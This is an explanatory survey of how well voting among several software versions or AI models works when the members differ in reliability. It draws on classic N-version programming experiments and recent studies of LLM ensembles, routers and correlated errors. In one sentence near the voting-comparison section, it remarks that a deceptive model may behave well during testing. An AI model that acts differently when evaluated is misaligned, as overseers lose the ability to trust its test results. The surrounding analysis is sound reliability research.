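Agreement between models can be informative even when each is usually wrong. Suppose two independent models that each score 37% on HLE-Diamond, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, agree on one answer, while a model that scores 68%, as Claude Opus 5.5 does, gives another. The pair is more likely to be right than the stronger model if each model's errors are spread evenly over at least seven wrong answers.

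However, errors are seldom spread evenly among the wrong answers. A difficult question often has one tempting wrong answer, and in McAllister and colleagues' simulations the advantage disappeared when nearly all errors led to the same output. Some tasks also have few possible answers. A model that judges whether conduct is acceptable answers a yes-or-no question, so the stricter condition applies.

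### Pairs that fail only when both members fail

Some systems need only one working member. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, two programs monitor a nuclear plant, and either can order a shutdown. The system misses an emergency only if both programs miss it. A weaker partner cannot outvote a stronger one here, so the comparison between unequal members works differently than in a vote.

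Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why the two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Each input has a difficulty, the probability that a program written by a given method will fail on it. If two teams work in complete isolation, the probability that both programs fail on one particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = f² + Var

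where f is the average failure rate of a single program and Var is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. Independence would give f² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true. Knowing that one program has failed makes it likelier that the input was a hard one, and so that the other failed too.

In the toy example with five inputs, the average failure rate is 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.000034. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the true probability as 0.0037, over a hundred times higher, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

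The variance matters for majority votes too. Eckhardt and Lee worked out a case where the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000 and no input makes more than a tenth of all possible programs fail. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. In cases where some inputs make more than half of all possible programs fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs, so voting can do harm even if the average program almost never fails.

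Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The probability that both programs fail becomes

f_A f_B + Cov(A,B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods, and negative if inputs that are difficult for one are easy for the other. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that if no input were difficult for both methods, the pair could in principle never fail, even if both programs contained faults.

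Suppose a project has chosen method A for its first program and A is the more reliable method. The second program should nevertheless come from B if

f_A f_B + Cov(A,B) < f_A² + Var(A)

The right side describes two programs written separately using method A. Dividing both sides by f_A shows that B is the better partner if, on inputs where the first program fails, a B program fails less often than a second A program would. B's failures on other inputs do not matter, because the first program handles them.

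Suppose 10% of inputs are hard and 90% are routine. Programs made by method A fail on 10% of hard inputs and never on routine ones, so f_A = 0.01. Programs made by method B fail on 5% of hard inputs and 2% of routine ones, so f_B = 0.023. For two A programs, f_A² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0009, so both fail on 1 input in 1,000. For a mixed pair, f_A f_B is 0.00023 and the covariance is 0.00027, so both fail on 1 input in 2,000. The mixed pair fails half as often, although a B program alone fails more than twice as often as an A program. If B programs instead failed on 15% of hard inputs, the mixed pair would fail on 1.5 inputs in 1,000, and two A programs would be the better choice.

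Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different but much less reliable partner may make a pair of methods worse, and that two mediocre methods may make a better pair than the two best ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often each method fails on each kind of input, and developers generally have, at best, a rough idea of each method's average quality. If the methods are equally good and the system needs only one working program, it is best to spread the programs as evenly as possible over the available methods. This advice can fail for a majority vote among three programs, since there are examples in which programs from three different but equally reliable methods do worse than three from one method.

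These models also assume that the two teams never influence each other. Salako and Strigini added influences that reach both teams, such as an ambiguous specification or a shared set of test cases. If the same influence makes both teams more likely to fail on an input, the probability that both fail on it is higher than the product of their separate probabilities, and the formula gains another covariance term. AI developers that train on overlapping data would share such an influence. But a shared influence can also improve both programs. Correcting a mistake in the specification for every team makes every version more reliable, so isolating the teams completely is not always best.

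Unlike a manager who must choose methods before any program is written, users of finished AI models can run both models on the same questions and count how often both fail. Replacing one of two identical copies of a program with any other program cannot raise the rate of joint failures, and lowers it if the replacement succeeds on some questions where the original fails. By this measure, even a much weaker partner is harmless. However, the measure counts only missed emergencies, and if either model can order a shutdown, a weak one may order many unnecessary shutdowns.

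## Experiments with software versions of unequal reliability

The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment varied widely in reliability, although each had passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs. Students at two universities wrote them in Pascal. Each program read a set of radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of the program's 241 output bits was wrong. On a million further inputs, six programs never failed, another two failed a total of six times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, which was just over half of all the failures in the experiment.

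Knight and Leveson also found that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the results to calculate how well voting would have done. Averaged over every possible group of three, a majority vote failed on 37 inputs per million, compared with 698 for the average single program, an improvement by a factor of 19. With independent failures, the average group would have failed on about one input per million.

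Much of the 19-fold improvement is due to the worst program. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it, the average single program failed 354 times per million and the average group of three failed 32 times, so the improvement fell to 11-fold. One bad program greatly raises the average failure rate of single programs, but it has little effect on a vote when the other two programs are nearly always right. Nine of the 27 programs failed less often alone than the average group of three did.

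### Twenty programs that failed on 0.4% to 63% of inputs

Knight and Leveson's programs were all right on at least 99% of inputs, but AI models are less reliable than that on hard questions. Vouk and McAllister (1991), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, tested much less reliable programs. They used 20 versions of an avionics program, each 2,000 to 5,000 lines long, and deliberately tested them before certification testing so that many faults remained. On 500 random inputs, two versions failed 0.4% of the time, eight failed 7% to 13%, four failed 34% to 40%, and six failed 58% to 63%. The worst version was wrong about as often as Kimi K3.1 Pro is on HLE-Diamond. Eight of the versions also gave the same wrong answer on 15 of 500 inputs.

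Vouk and McAllister formed groups of three, five and seven versions and compared each group's vote with its best member. In one very unbalanced group, one version was right on all 500 test inputs and the other two were right on only about 40% of them. A majority vote among these three was right on 209 inputs. On the other 291, all three gave different answers, so there was no majority. Picking one of the three answers at random in those cases raised the total to 302, compared with the best member's 500.

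Balanced groups did much better. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, used the same 20 programs and reported on a group of three whose members averaged 92% and differed by only a few percentage points. The group's majority vote was right on 486 of 500 inputs, compared with 470 for its best member.

Vouk and McAllister simulated voting in groups of five versions with independent errors. Each group had an average reliability of 95%, and there were four possible outputs. The vote was more reliable than the best version as long as the standard deviation of the five reliabilities stayed below about 0.03, or three percentage points. Above that, the best version's reliability rose sharply and overtook the vote's.

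Simple arithmetic explains this threshold. A strict majority of five equal versions at 95% is right about 99.9% of the time, so a single version must be nearly perfect to do better than that. If one version reaches 100% while the average stays at 95%, the other four must average 93.75%. When those four are equal, the standard deviation is 0.028, the smallest at which a perfect version can occur.

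The threshold of 0.03 therefore applies only to an average of 95%. For five versions, the threshold is a little over half the average failure rate, whatever that rate is, so an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower it to a standard deviation of about 0.0006. Knight and Leveson's programs had a standard deviation of about 0.002, more than twice their average failure rate. By this measure they were very unequal, even though all of them scored above 99%.

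Vouk and McAllister also tried methods that add an acceptance test to the vote or, like recovery blocks, replace the vote with one. In most groups, the most reliable method was to vote first and use the acceptance test only if the vote gave no answer. But when the members' reliabilities differed greatly, the best version alone did better than every method they tried. The software was unfinished, and a project would normally reject a version that fails on more than half of its inputs, but AI models don't have to pass such a test before they are used.

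### Weighting versions by their record

Maximum likelihood voting, which Leung proposed in 1995, works like log-odds weighting but allows more than two possible outputs. It takes each version's reliability from its past record. For each answer given, the voter calculates how probable the whole set of outputs would be if that answer were correct. A version with reliability p contributes a factor of p if it gave that answer, and (1 − p)/(r − 1) if it gave a different one, where r is the number of possible outputs. The voter multiplies these factors and returns the answer with the largest product.

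Suppose one version is right 99% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and there are three possible outputs. The two weaker versions give the same answer, and the strong one gives a different answer. The product for the strong version's answer is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.04. The product for the weaker versions' answer is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.005, or about 0.002. The voter therefore selects the strong version's answer, whereas a majority vote would select the weaker versions' answer.

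Kim and colleagues measured each version's record on one set of 500 inputs and tested the voting on another. The programs' outputs were decimal numbers, so the number of possible outputs, r, was unknown. Kim and colleagues set r to the number of different answers the versions gave on each input. When several answers were equally likely to be correct, the voter returned the one from the version with the best record.

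In most groups, this weighted vote was at least as reliable as the best member, and sometimes more so. A simple majority vote usually did worse than the best member, especially in groups of three. Weighting helped most when the members were unreliable on average or very unequal, and its advantage shrank as groups grew from three to seven. In one group of seven, the weighted vote was right on 481 of 500 inputs, compared with 470 for the best member and 442 for a majority vote, but taking the most common answer without weights did slightly better, with 485.

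Weighted voting was sometimes much less accurate than the best version in the group. One group of five included a version that was right on all 500 inputs, but the weighted vote was right on only 467. In another group with the same perfect version, the weighted vote was right on 481 and a simple majority on 486. This is probably because the weighting formula assumes independent errors, so several versions that share a fault can together outweigh a much better one. Kim and colleagues concluded that weighting is better on average but not in every case, and they worried about its safety where lives are at stake. Weighting also requires extra testing to measure each version's reliability.

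### Several ordinary versions or one good one

A project that can afford three teams could instead spend the whole budget on one very good program. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are the better investment, especially where failures are expensive. Boeing had relied on one exceptionally good software channel for the 777, while Airbus had relied at least partly on several.

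Hatton accepted that versions do not fail independently, but argued that voting still reduces failures more than a single team could using the best available methods. In Knight and Leveson's data, one program would have had to be 19 times as reliable as the average program to match the average three-program voting system. Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as projects demanded higher reliability.

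Littlewood and colleagues replied that Hatton's argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that voting improves more on a single version as the versions get better. To test this assumption, they removed Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time, starting with the worst, to imitate a better development process. The improvement factor fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose to 47 after nine and 92 after fifteen. When they removed the best programs instead, the factor mostly fell. On the whole, the results support Hatton, though the highest factors are based on very few failures.

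Their other dataset came from 20 programs that Eckhardt and colleagues had tested on about 900,000 inputs each. The tests covered six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Here voting generally helped less when the programs were more reliable.

| Failures per million, average single version | Failures per million, average vote of three | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |
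| 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 |

In the condition where these programs were most reliable, a team could have matched the vote's reliability by halving the failure rate of one average version, a much easier target than a 19-fold improvement.

Littlewood and colleagues conceded that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Removing bad programs afterwards also differs from developing better ones. But the opposite trends still undermine Hatton's general claim, because developers cannot know in advance which trend their versions will follow. In a survey published a year later, Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence that using several versions increases reliability, but no agreement on how much.

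### Programs written by AI models

AI models have made it cheap to produce several versions, so cost is now a weaker objection to N-version programming. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. They kept the original specification and again ran an acceptance test of 200 inputs, followed by a million further inputs. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance test. Of the 21 that failed, 12 had not produced the required files, 5 crashed, and 4 gave wrong answers.

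On the million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times on average across all 17,296 possible groups. Voting also raised the chance of having no failures from 56% for a single program to 68% for a group of three. Ron and colleagues concluded that N-version programming with AI agents is useful in practice.

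But as with the students' programs, one bad program accounts for much of the benefit. It produced 56% of all failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed 173 times, not far above the 131 for groups of three.

Voting helped much less with mistakes that many programs shared. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In two places, the specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in all three languages and from several developers made this mistake. The groups of three programs that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on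 the same inputs. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so a user who happened to choose Codex would have gained nothing from voting.

This experiment used a single specification and one program from each combination of agent system, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was much broader, with twelve models, five programming languages and 224 programming-contest problems. It left out problems that were too easy or too hard to show differences between programs, and admitted only programs that passed three basic tests. The models were very unequal, with the strongest, GPT-OSS, solving problems completely 80% of the time and the weakest less than 30%.

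A program or a vote counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. By this standard, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were less than half of what independent failures would have given, and only about a quarter when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Using different programming languages or prompts mattered much less than using different models.

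No combination did better than the strongest model alone. Votes among programs from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, the most reliable pair of models, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS reached 0.98 by itself. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the strongest single model before paying for several versions. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, so the exact figures may not apply to current leading models.

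Two models of unequal reliability can still fail in usefully different ways. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, although GPT-OSS solved problems completely almost twice as often. Groups of five programs from these two models achieved 69% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, the highest share of any pair. But Nogueira and colleagues measured this improvement against the average of the group's members, so the groups did not necessarily beat GPT-OSS.

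In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues studied pairs of programs instead of majority votes. A pair fails only when both programs fail. They used 14 models to write programs for three old contest problems and compared these with thousands of programs people had written before AI models were common. They measured the benefit of pairing by dividing the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs.

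Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program usually gave the largest improvement over single programs. On a problem about whether one number divides the factorial of another, when single programs failed on about one in 100,000 inputs, the improvement was a factor of 407 for mixed pairs, 212 for two human-written programs and 119 for two AI-written programs.

Programs written by people and by AI models often failed on different inputs. One problem takes two numbers. On 3,725 of its 5,000 tests, the human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, and programs from commercial AI models failed about 2.5% of the time. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of the tests, so many of the human programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first.

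Almeida and colleagues warn that a weak partner can make a pair look far better than it is. For one problem, pairing human programs with programs from smaller, locally run models gave an improvement factor of over 2.9 million, but almost all of the pairs' reliability came from the human programs.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one program fails once in 100,000 inputs, and its partner fails independently on half of all inputs. The pair fails once in 200,000 inputs. The average failure rate of the two programs is about 1 in 4, so the pair appears 50,000 times as reliable as a single program, but it is only twice as reliable as the good program.

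### Comparing a vote with the average version or with the best

In three of these experiments, voting did better on average than the average version but worse than the best one, so whether it looks worthwhile depends on which version it replaces.

| Experiment | Average version alone | Average vote of three | Best version or model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, failures per million | 698 | 37 | 0 |
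| Ron and colleagues, failures per million | 387 | 131 | 0 |
| Nogueira and colleagues, failures per 100 | 12 | 10 | 2 |

Comparing a vote's failure rate with the average version's makes voting look better than it is. One very bad version can greatly raise the average, but the other versions usually outvote it, so making that version even worse would make voting look more useful. The average is the right comparison only for someone who would otherwise pick a version at random.

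Anyone who knows which version is best should compare the vote with that version. Bad versions do not affect its failure rate, so they cannot make the vote look good. However, this comparison can be slightly unfair to voting if the experimenter picks the best version after seeing the results, because a real user has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. Kim and colleagues, for example, chose the best member of each group from the same test run that they used to score the votes.

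Voting protects users against that mistake. A program picked at random from the 48 in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had a 44% chance of failing at least once, and the worst one failed 10,469 times. A vote among three programs picked at random had a 32% chance of failing at least once, and the worst group failed 419 times. But voting would have added a risk for a user who already had a program that never failed, because two others added at random had about a one in seven chance of sharing failures and could then outvote the good program.

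The value of this protection depends on how hard it is to tell good versions from bad ones. In the avionics experiment, 500 inputs were enough, since the two most reliable versions on one set of inputs were also the two most reliable on the other. Knight and Leveson's 200-input test could not separate their best program from their worst. They would have needed about 475 inputs to be 99% sure of seeing the worst program fail, and about 50,000 for a program in the middle of the ranking.

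Users of AI models can usually find out which model is most capable. Fifty questions from HLE-Diamond, for example, would nearly always show that Claude Opus 5.5 is better at them than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A vote meant to give more accurate answers should therefore have to beat the best model. It is much harder to test which model would deceive its users, because a deceptive model may behave well during the test. Protection against an unknown bad member is therefore worth more when the concern is deception.

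## Votes among AI models of unequal capability

A majority vote among AI models from different developers usually does worse than its best member, at least when nobody has chosen the members to complement one another. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested 20 to 30 models on three sets of questions and examined every possible group of three models. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions. TruthfulQA, also multiple-choice, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. MuSiQue requires models to combine facts from several passages and write a short answer.

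| Question set | Models | Groups of three | Groups whose vote beat the best member | Average gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30 | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | 22 | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

In each of these groups, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. But a vote of three corrects the best member only if both of the others are right. On MMLU-Pro, the best member was wrong and the other two were right on about 2% of questions in the average group, while the best member was right and the other two were wrong on about 6%. The imbalance was larger on the other two sets.

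These results don't show what a careful user could achieve. Kim included every combination of three models, and the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 49% to 85%, so many groups combined one strong model with two much weaker ones. Kim also counted a question as a failure if all three members gave different answers. A user could instead follow the best member, which would sometimes be right. On the other hand, Kim left out questions on which any model in the pool gave an unreadable answer, and these tended to be hard. When Kim restored the MMLU-Pro questions that all three members of a group had answered, the share of successful groups fell to 7.8%.

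### The arithmetic of three votes

The gain from a vote of three depends on just three quantities. Let B be the accuracy of the best member, D the share of questions on which two members are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F the all-wrong rate. Then the gain over the best member is

G = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

The shared failure rates of the three pairs add up to 3D. This sum counts a question once if exactly two members get it wrong and three times if all three do. The vote fails only once on each such question, so subtracting 2F removes the extra counts and gives the vote's failure rate, 3D − 2F.

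Suppose the best of three models answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, and each pair of models fails together on 10. If all three fail together on 8 questions, the vote fails on 30 − 16 = 14 and beats the best model by one question. If all three fail together on 5, the vote fails on 20 and does worse than the best model by five. For a fixed number of shared failures per pair, the vote fails on fewer questions when the pairs' failures fall on the same questions.

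People who build groups of models often choose the members by a diversity score, on the theory that models with different errors can correct each other. Kim tested five such scores and found that some of them mostly measure how bad the models are. What Kim calls strict diversity is the share of questions that two models do not both get right. It equals

2(1 − average accuracy) − share of questions both get wrong

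Two models that are each 90% accurate and fail together on 6% of questions have a strict diversity of 14%, while two that are each 60% accurate and fail together on 30% score 50%. The weaker pair looks more diverse because it makes more mistakes. In Kim's groups, the rank correlation between strict diversity and the members' average failure rate was between 0.97 and 0.99.

On all three question sets, groups with higher strict diversity gained less from voting. After Kim adjusted for the accuracy of the best member and the average accuracy, the relationship reversed on the two multiple-choice sets, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24, and disappeared on MuSiQue. So differences between models may help when accuracy is held equal, but the effect is modest. When Kim tried to predict the gain on new questions, the three members' accuracies alone explained 51% to 65% of the variation, and none of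 the five diversity scores meaningfully improved the predictions.

To imitate a user who has to pick the best member in advance, Kim also chose it on a random half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. Voting now won in 16.2% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 12.8% on TruthfulQA and 3.4% on MuSiQue. It won more often than before only because the member chosen on one half was not the best on the other in 13% to 16% of cases. Picking a model on a couple of hundred test questions was still at least as good as voting in more than four groups out of five.

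### Questions that every member gets wrong

No vote can return a correct answer that none of its members gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) used this fact to limit the accuracy of every method that returns one of the members' answers, including majority votes, weighted votes and routers, which select a model to answer each question. If the all-wrong rate is β, the accuracy of any of these methods is at most 1 − β. Their maximum improvement over the best member, here called the available gain, is therefore that member's failure rate minus β. The limit does not apply to a method that generates a new answer from the members' attempts.

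Chen measured the all-wrong rate with up to 67 models from 21 developers on mathematics problems (MATH-500), difficult programming problems, and graduate-level science questions with four options each (GPQA-Diamond).

| Questions | Models | Best model | All-wrong rate | Limit | Available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% | 11.2 points |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% | 9.6 points |
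| Science, multiple-choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% | 15.4 points |

The all-wrong rates are rough, because they come from only 17 of 330 mathematics problems, 5 of 63 programming problems and none of 130 science questions. The zero for science is also misleading, because with four answer options a large pool will nearly always contain a model that guesses correctly. If 20 models guessed independently, they would all miss only 0.3% of the time. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Lucky guesses raise the limit, but a router cannot predict which model will make them.

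Chen tested how much of the available gain four routers could capture, using a pool of 15 models and a mixture of fairly easy questions. The best model was right 92.3% of the time, and the most a router could reach was 96.7%, leaving 4.4 points to gain. A simple router trained on the words in each question captured 9% of this gain, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Two more elaborate trained routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a description of every model's strengths, and it always chose the model that was best overall.

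Chen attributes this to the wording of a question carrying little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. This is plausible, but the routers had little to gain on such easy questions, and Chen did not train any on the harder sets, where they could have gained more. Routing can still save money. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. On new questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than dividing questions between the two models at random for the same cost.

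A large available gain may even be a warning sign, since adding weak models to a group can increase that gain. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared routing, majority voting and selection by a judge model on three sets of difficult science questions. Larger groups always seemed to do worse. The groups with the least available gain, such as models from one family or models that got mostly the same questions right, often did best in practice.

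### Shared errors within and across developers

Models from different developers share somewhat fewer errors than models from the same developer. In Chen's pool of 15 models, the average error correlation on the mixed questions was 0.53 within a developer and 0.46 across developers. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* shows a larger difference on medical questions, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. On a general knowledge test, the correlations were about 0.8 within OpenAI's family and 0.6 to 0.7 across families.

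The two sets of figures use different measures. Chen's are ordinary correlations between the models' right and wrong answers. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* assumes that each model has a hidden score on every question and fails when the score falls below a threshold, and estimates the correlation between those scores. This gives higher numbers for the same answers. On the mathematics problems, for example, Chen obtained 0.53 by the ordinary measure and 0.78 by the hidden-score measure. By either measure, models from different lineages make many of the same mistakes.

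More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models and measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement on correct answers therefore does not raise the rate. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and also for models with the same developer or base architecture.

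The finding complicates the advice to use members of similar quality. Replacing weak members with strong ones narrows the capability gap, but the strong ones are more likely to agree on a wrong answer, and a wrong answer needs agreement to win a vote. The cause of this agreement is less clear. According to the study, some wrong answers are closer to being correct, and better models may choose them for that reason. Two strong models could therefore make the same mistake without having learned it from the same data.

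Correlations between pairs of models also cannot determine the all-wrong rate for three or more models, as Chen proved. This is why the two cases with 100 questions above could have the same shared failures per pair but opposite results. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%. Using the separate correlation of every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two AI models and became steadily worse as Chen added more.

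The likely reason is that some questions are too hard for every model, much as some inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory are difficult for any program. If 5% of questions are like this, and each model fails independently on 20% of the rest, then three models are all wrong on 5.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%.

### A medical committee of twelve models

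In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested voting on 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions, using a larger and a smaller model from each of six developers. The best of the twelve models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, was right on 88.3% of questions, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, on 65%. A vote of all twelve was right on 88.0% and cost 10.2 times as much as the best model alone. The difference in accuracy between the vote and the best model could easily be chance.

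The many weaker members did notably little harm. Three other models scored within about two points of the best one, and Nananukul and Kejriwal broke ties in favour of the member with the highest score. But a user gained nothing for the extra money. Voting among the six smaller models scored 85.1%, while the best of them scored 86.8% alone.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tried every smaller committee. The best had four models and reached 89.4%, which is 1.1 points above the best single model, at 3.1 times its price. They found it by scoring all 495 possible groups of four on the same questions, so a user choosing four models in advance could have expected a gain of at most 1.1 points. All twelve models failed on 3.5% of the questions, so the largest possible gain over the best single model was about 8.2 points. The best committee achieved only about an eighth of that, even though it was chosen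 with hindsight.

### Groups of similar quality

Chen obtained a better result by limiting the differences in accuracy. Across all 455 groups of three from the pool of 15 models, the vote's accuracy averaged 10 points below that of the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on the easier mixture. Chen then selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Groups of three different models from these six beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 random divisions of the data, and the mixed groups won every time, by 1 to 5 points.

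Repeated answers from the best model are a demanding comparison for a mixed group, because the best model gets as many attempts as the group. The mixed groups did better because their members' errors were less correlated (0.42) than the errors in the best model's repeated answers (0.80). On mathematics problems, where the correlation between models was higher (0.59), the mixed groups' advantage was 2 points and could have been chance.

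The models in this experiment were still fairly unequal. The odds that a model with 86.5% accuracy is right are 6.4 to 1, while the squared odds for a model with 74% accuracy are 8.1. By the earlier condition for independent errors, even the two weakest models could therefore improve on the strongest. Users of this method need to know each model's accuracy on the relevant kind of question well enough to exclude models that are too weak, but they don't need exact weights.

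Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, used simulations to test whether better weights could make up for a large accuracy gap between two models. Each model answered every question several times, and all the answers went into a weighted vote. The gain over the stronger model's own repeated answers shrank as the accuracy gap grew, whatever the weights. It also shrank as the models' errors became more correlated. When the models were equally good, the exact weights hardly mattered, and giving one model three times the other's weight still left a gain of 4.9 points.

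Mixed groups can also do well when their members discuss the answers. In *Mixture-of-Models*, Pecerskis and Smirnovs (2026) had three models propose answers, score one another's proposals without voting for their own, and try again over several rounds. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a group of small models reached 82.5%, compared with 74.2% for its best member taking the majority of three attempts. A group of larger models reached 91.1%, compared with 81.1% for its best member.

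Much of this gain came from having several rounds. When Pecerskis and Smirnovs ran the same procedure with three copies of one model, the copies reached 72.4% in the small group and 88.9% in the large one. The mixed groups therefore scored about 10 points and 2 points higher. This comparison somewhat favors the mixed groups, because in both cases the copied model was a Qwen model that had done worse alone than the group's best member. These percentages also come from whichever round turned out best. With a stopping rule based on agreement among the models, the mixed groups reached 80.0% and 90.0%.

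It can be hard to say which member of the small group is weak. Gemma-3-12B solved only 23% of the mathematics problems, far fewer than the other two models, but it was the best of the three on programming problems, solving 53%. Excluding it because of its mathematics results would have removed the group's best model for programming.

### Weights and members chosen from data

Unlike the software versions, an AI model may give different answers when asked the same question again, and weighted voting can take advantage of this. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, asked each model every question at least 80 times, gave each model a weight, and chose the answer with the largest weighted share.

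Suppose the leader gives the correct answer in 40% of its attempts and a particular wrong answer in 45%. A weaker model gives the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and that wrong answer in only 5%. On its own, the leader gets the question wrong. If the weaker model has a fifth of the total weight, the correct answer has a share of 38% and the wrong one 37%, so the group gets it right. A small weight can therefore correct the leader when its top two answers are nearly tied, but not when it consistently gives the same answer.

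On AIME 2025, a model with 90.0% accuracy and another with 73.0% reached 93.3% together, which is only one more of the 30 problems than the better model solved alone. As a stronger test, Komiyama and colleagues fitted vote weights for 165 groups of three models to the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 competition. The weighted groups matched or beat their best member in 106 cases and did worse in 59.

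The method needs problems with known answers to fit the weights. On AIME 2025, weights learned from five problems brought the group close to the accuracy of its best member, so a user needs more than five to expect a gain over that member. The method also needs many answers from each model to estimate how often the model gives each answer. Komiyama and colleagues prove that if a system takes only one answer, from a model chosen at random according to the weights, the best model should have all the weight.

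Another approach is to choose each model for what it adds to the group. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if all errors were independent, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model may be a better addition than a stronger one that repeats the group's mistakes. The study's method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers give the most new information about the correct answer.

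With twelve models and medical questions converted to yes-or-no form, this method chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then passed over some other strong OpenAI models in favor of models from Qwen, Moonshot and Google with accuracies of 77%, 76% and 73%. Groups of five chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so the five most accurate models together were hardly better than the best one. A rival method that put more emphasis on avoiding similar answers chose models with accuracies as low as 66%, and its groups were wrong about 17.3% of the time.

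This approach requires much more data than a ranking by accuracy, because the user has to estimate how often the models give each combination of answers. The study used 80% of its 8,366 questions for this estimate. Five models that answer yes or no can produce 32 combinations, but twelve can produce 4,096, many of which will be rare or absent in the data. The benefit therefore disappeared as groups grew. On the general knowledge test, the error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all thirteen.

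Even with perfect knowledge, correlation sets a limit. Suppose every model has accuracy a and every pair has the same correlation ρ between the hidden scores described earlier. As the number of models grows, the error rate of the best possible rule approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.55, the average that the study found on medical questions, the limit is 12.8%. A single leader with 88% accuracy would do better than an unlimited number of these models. Since Chen found that this kind of statistical model underestimates how often large groups fail together, the true limit may be worse.

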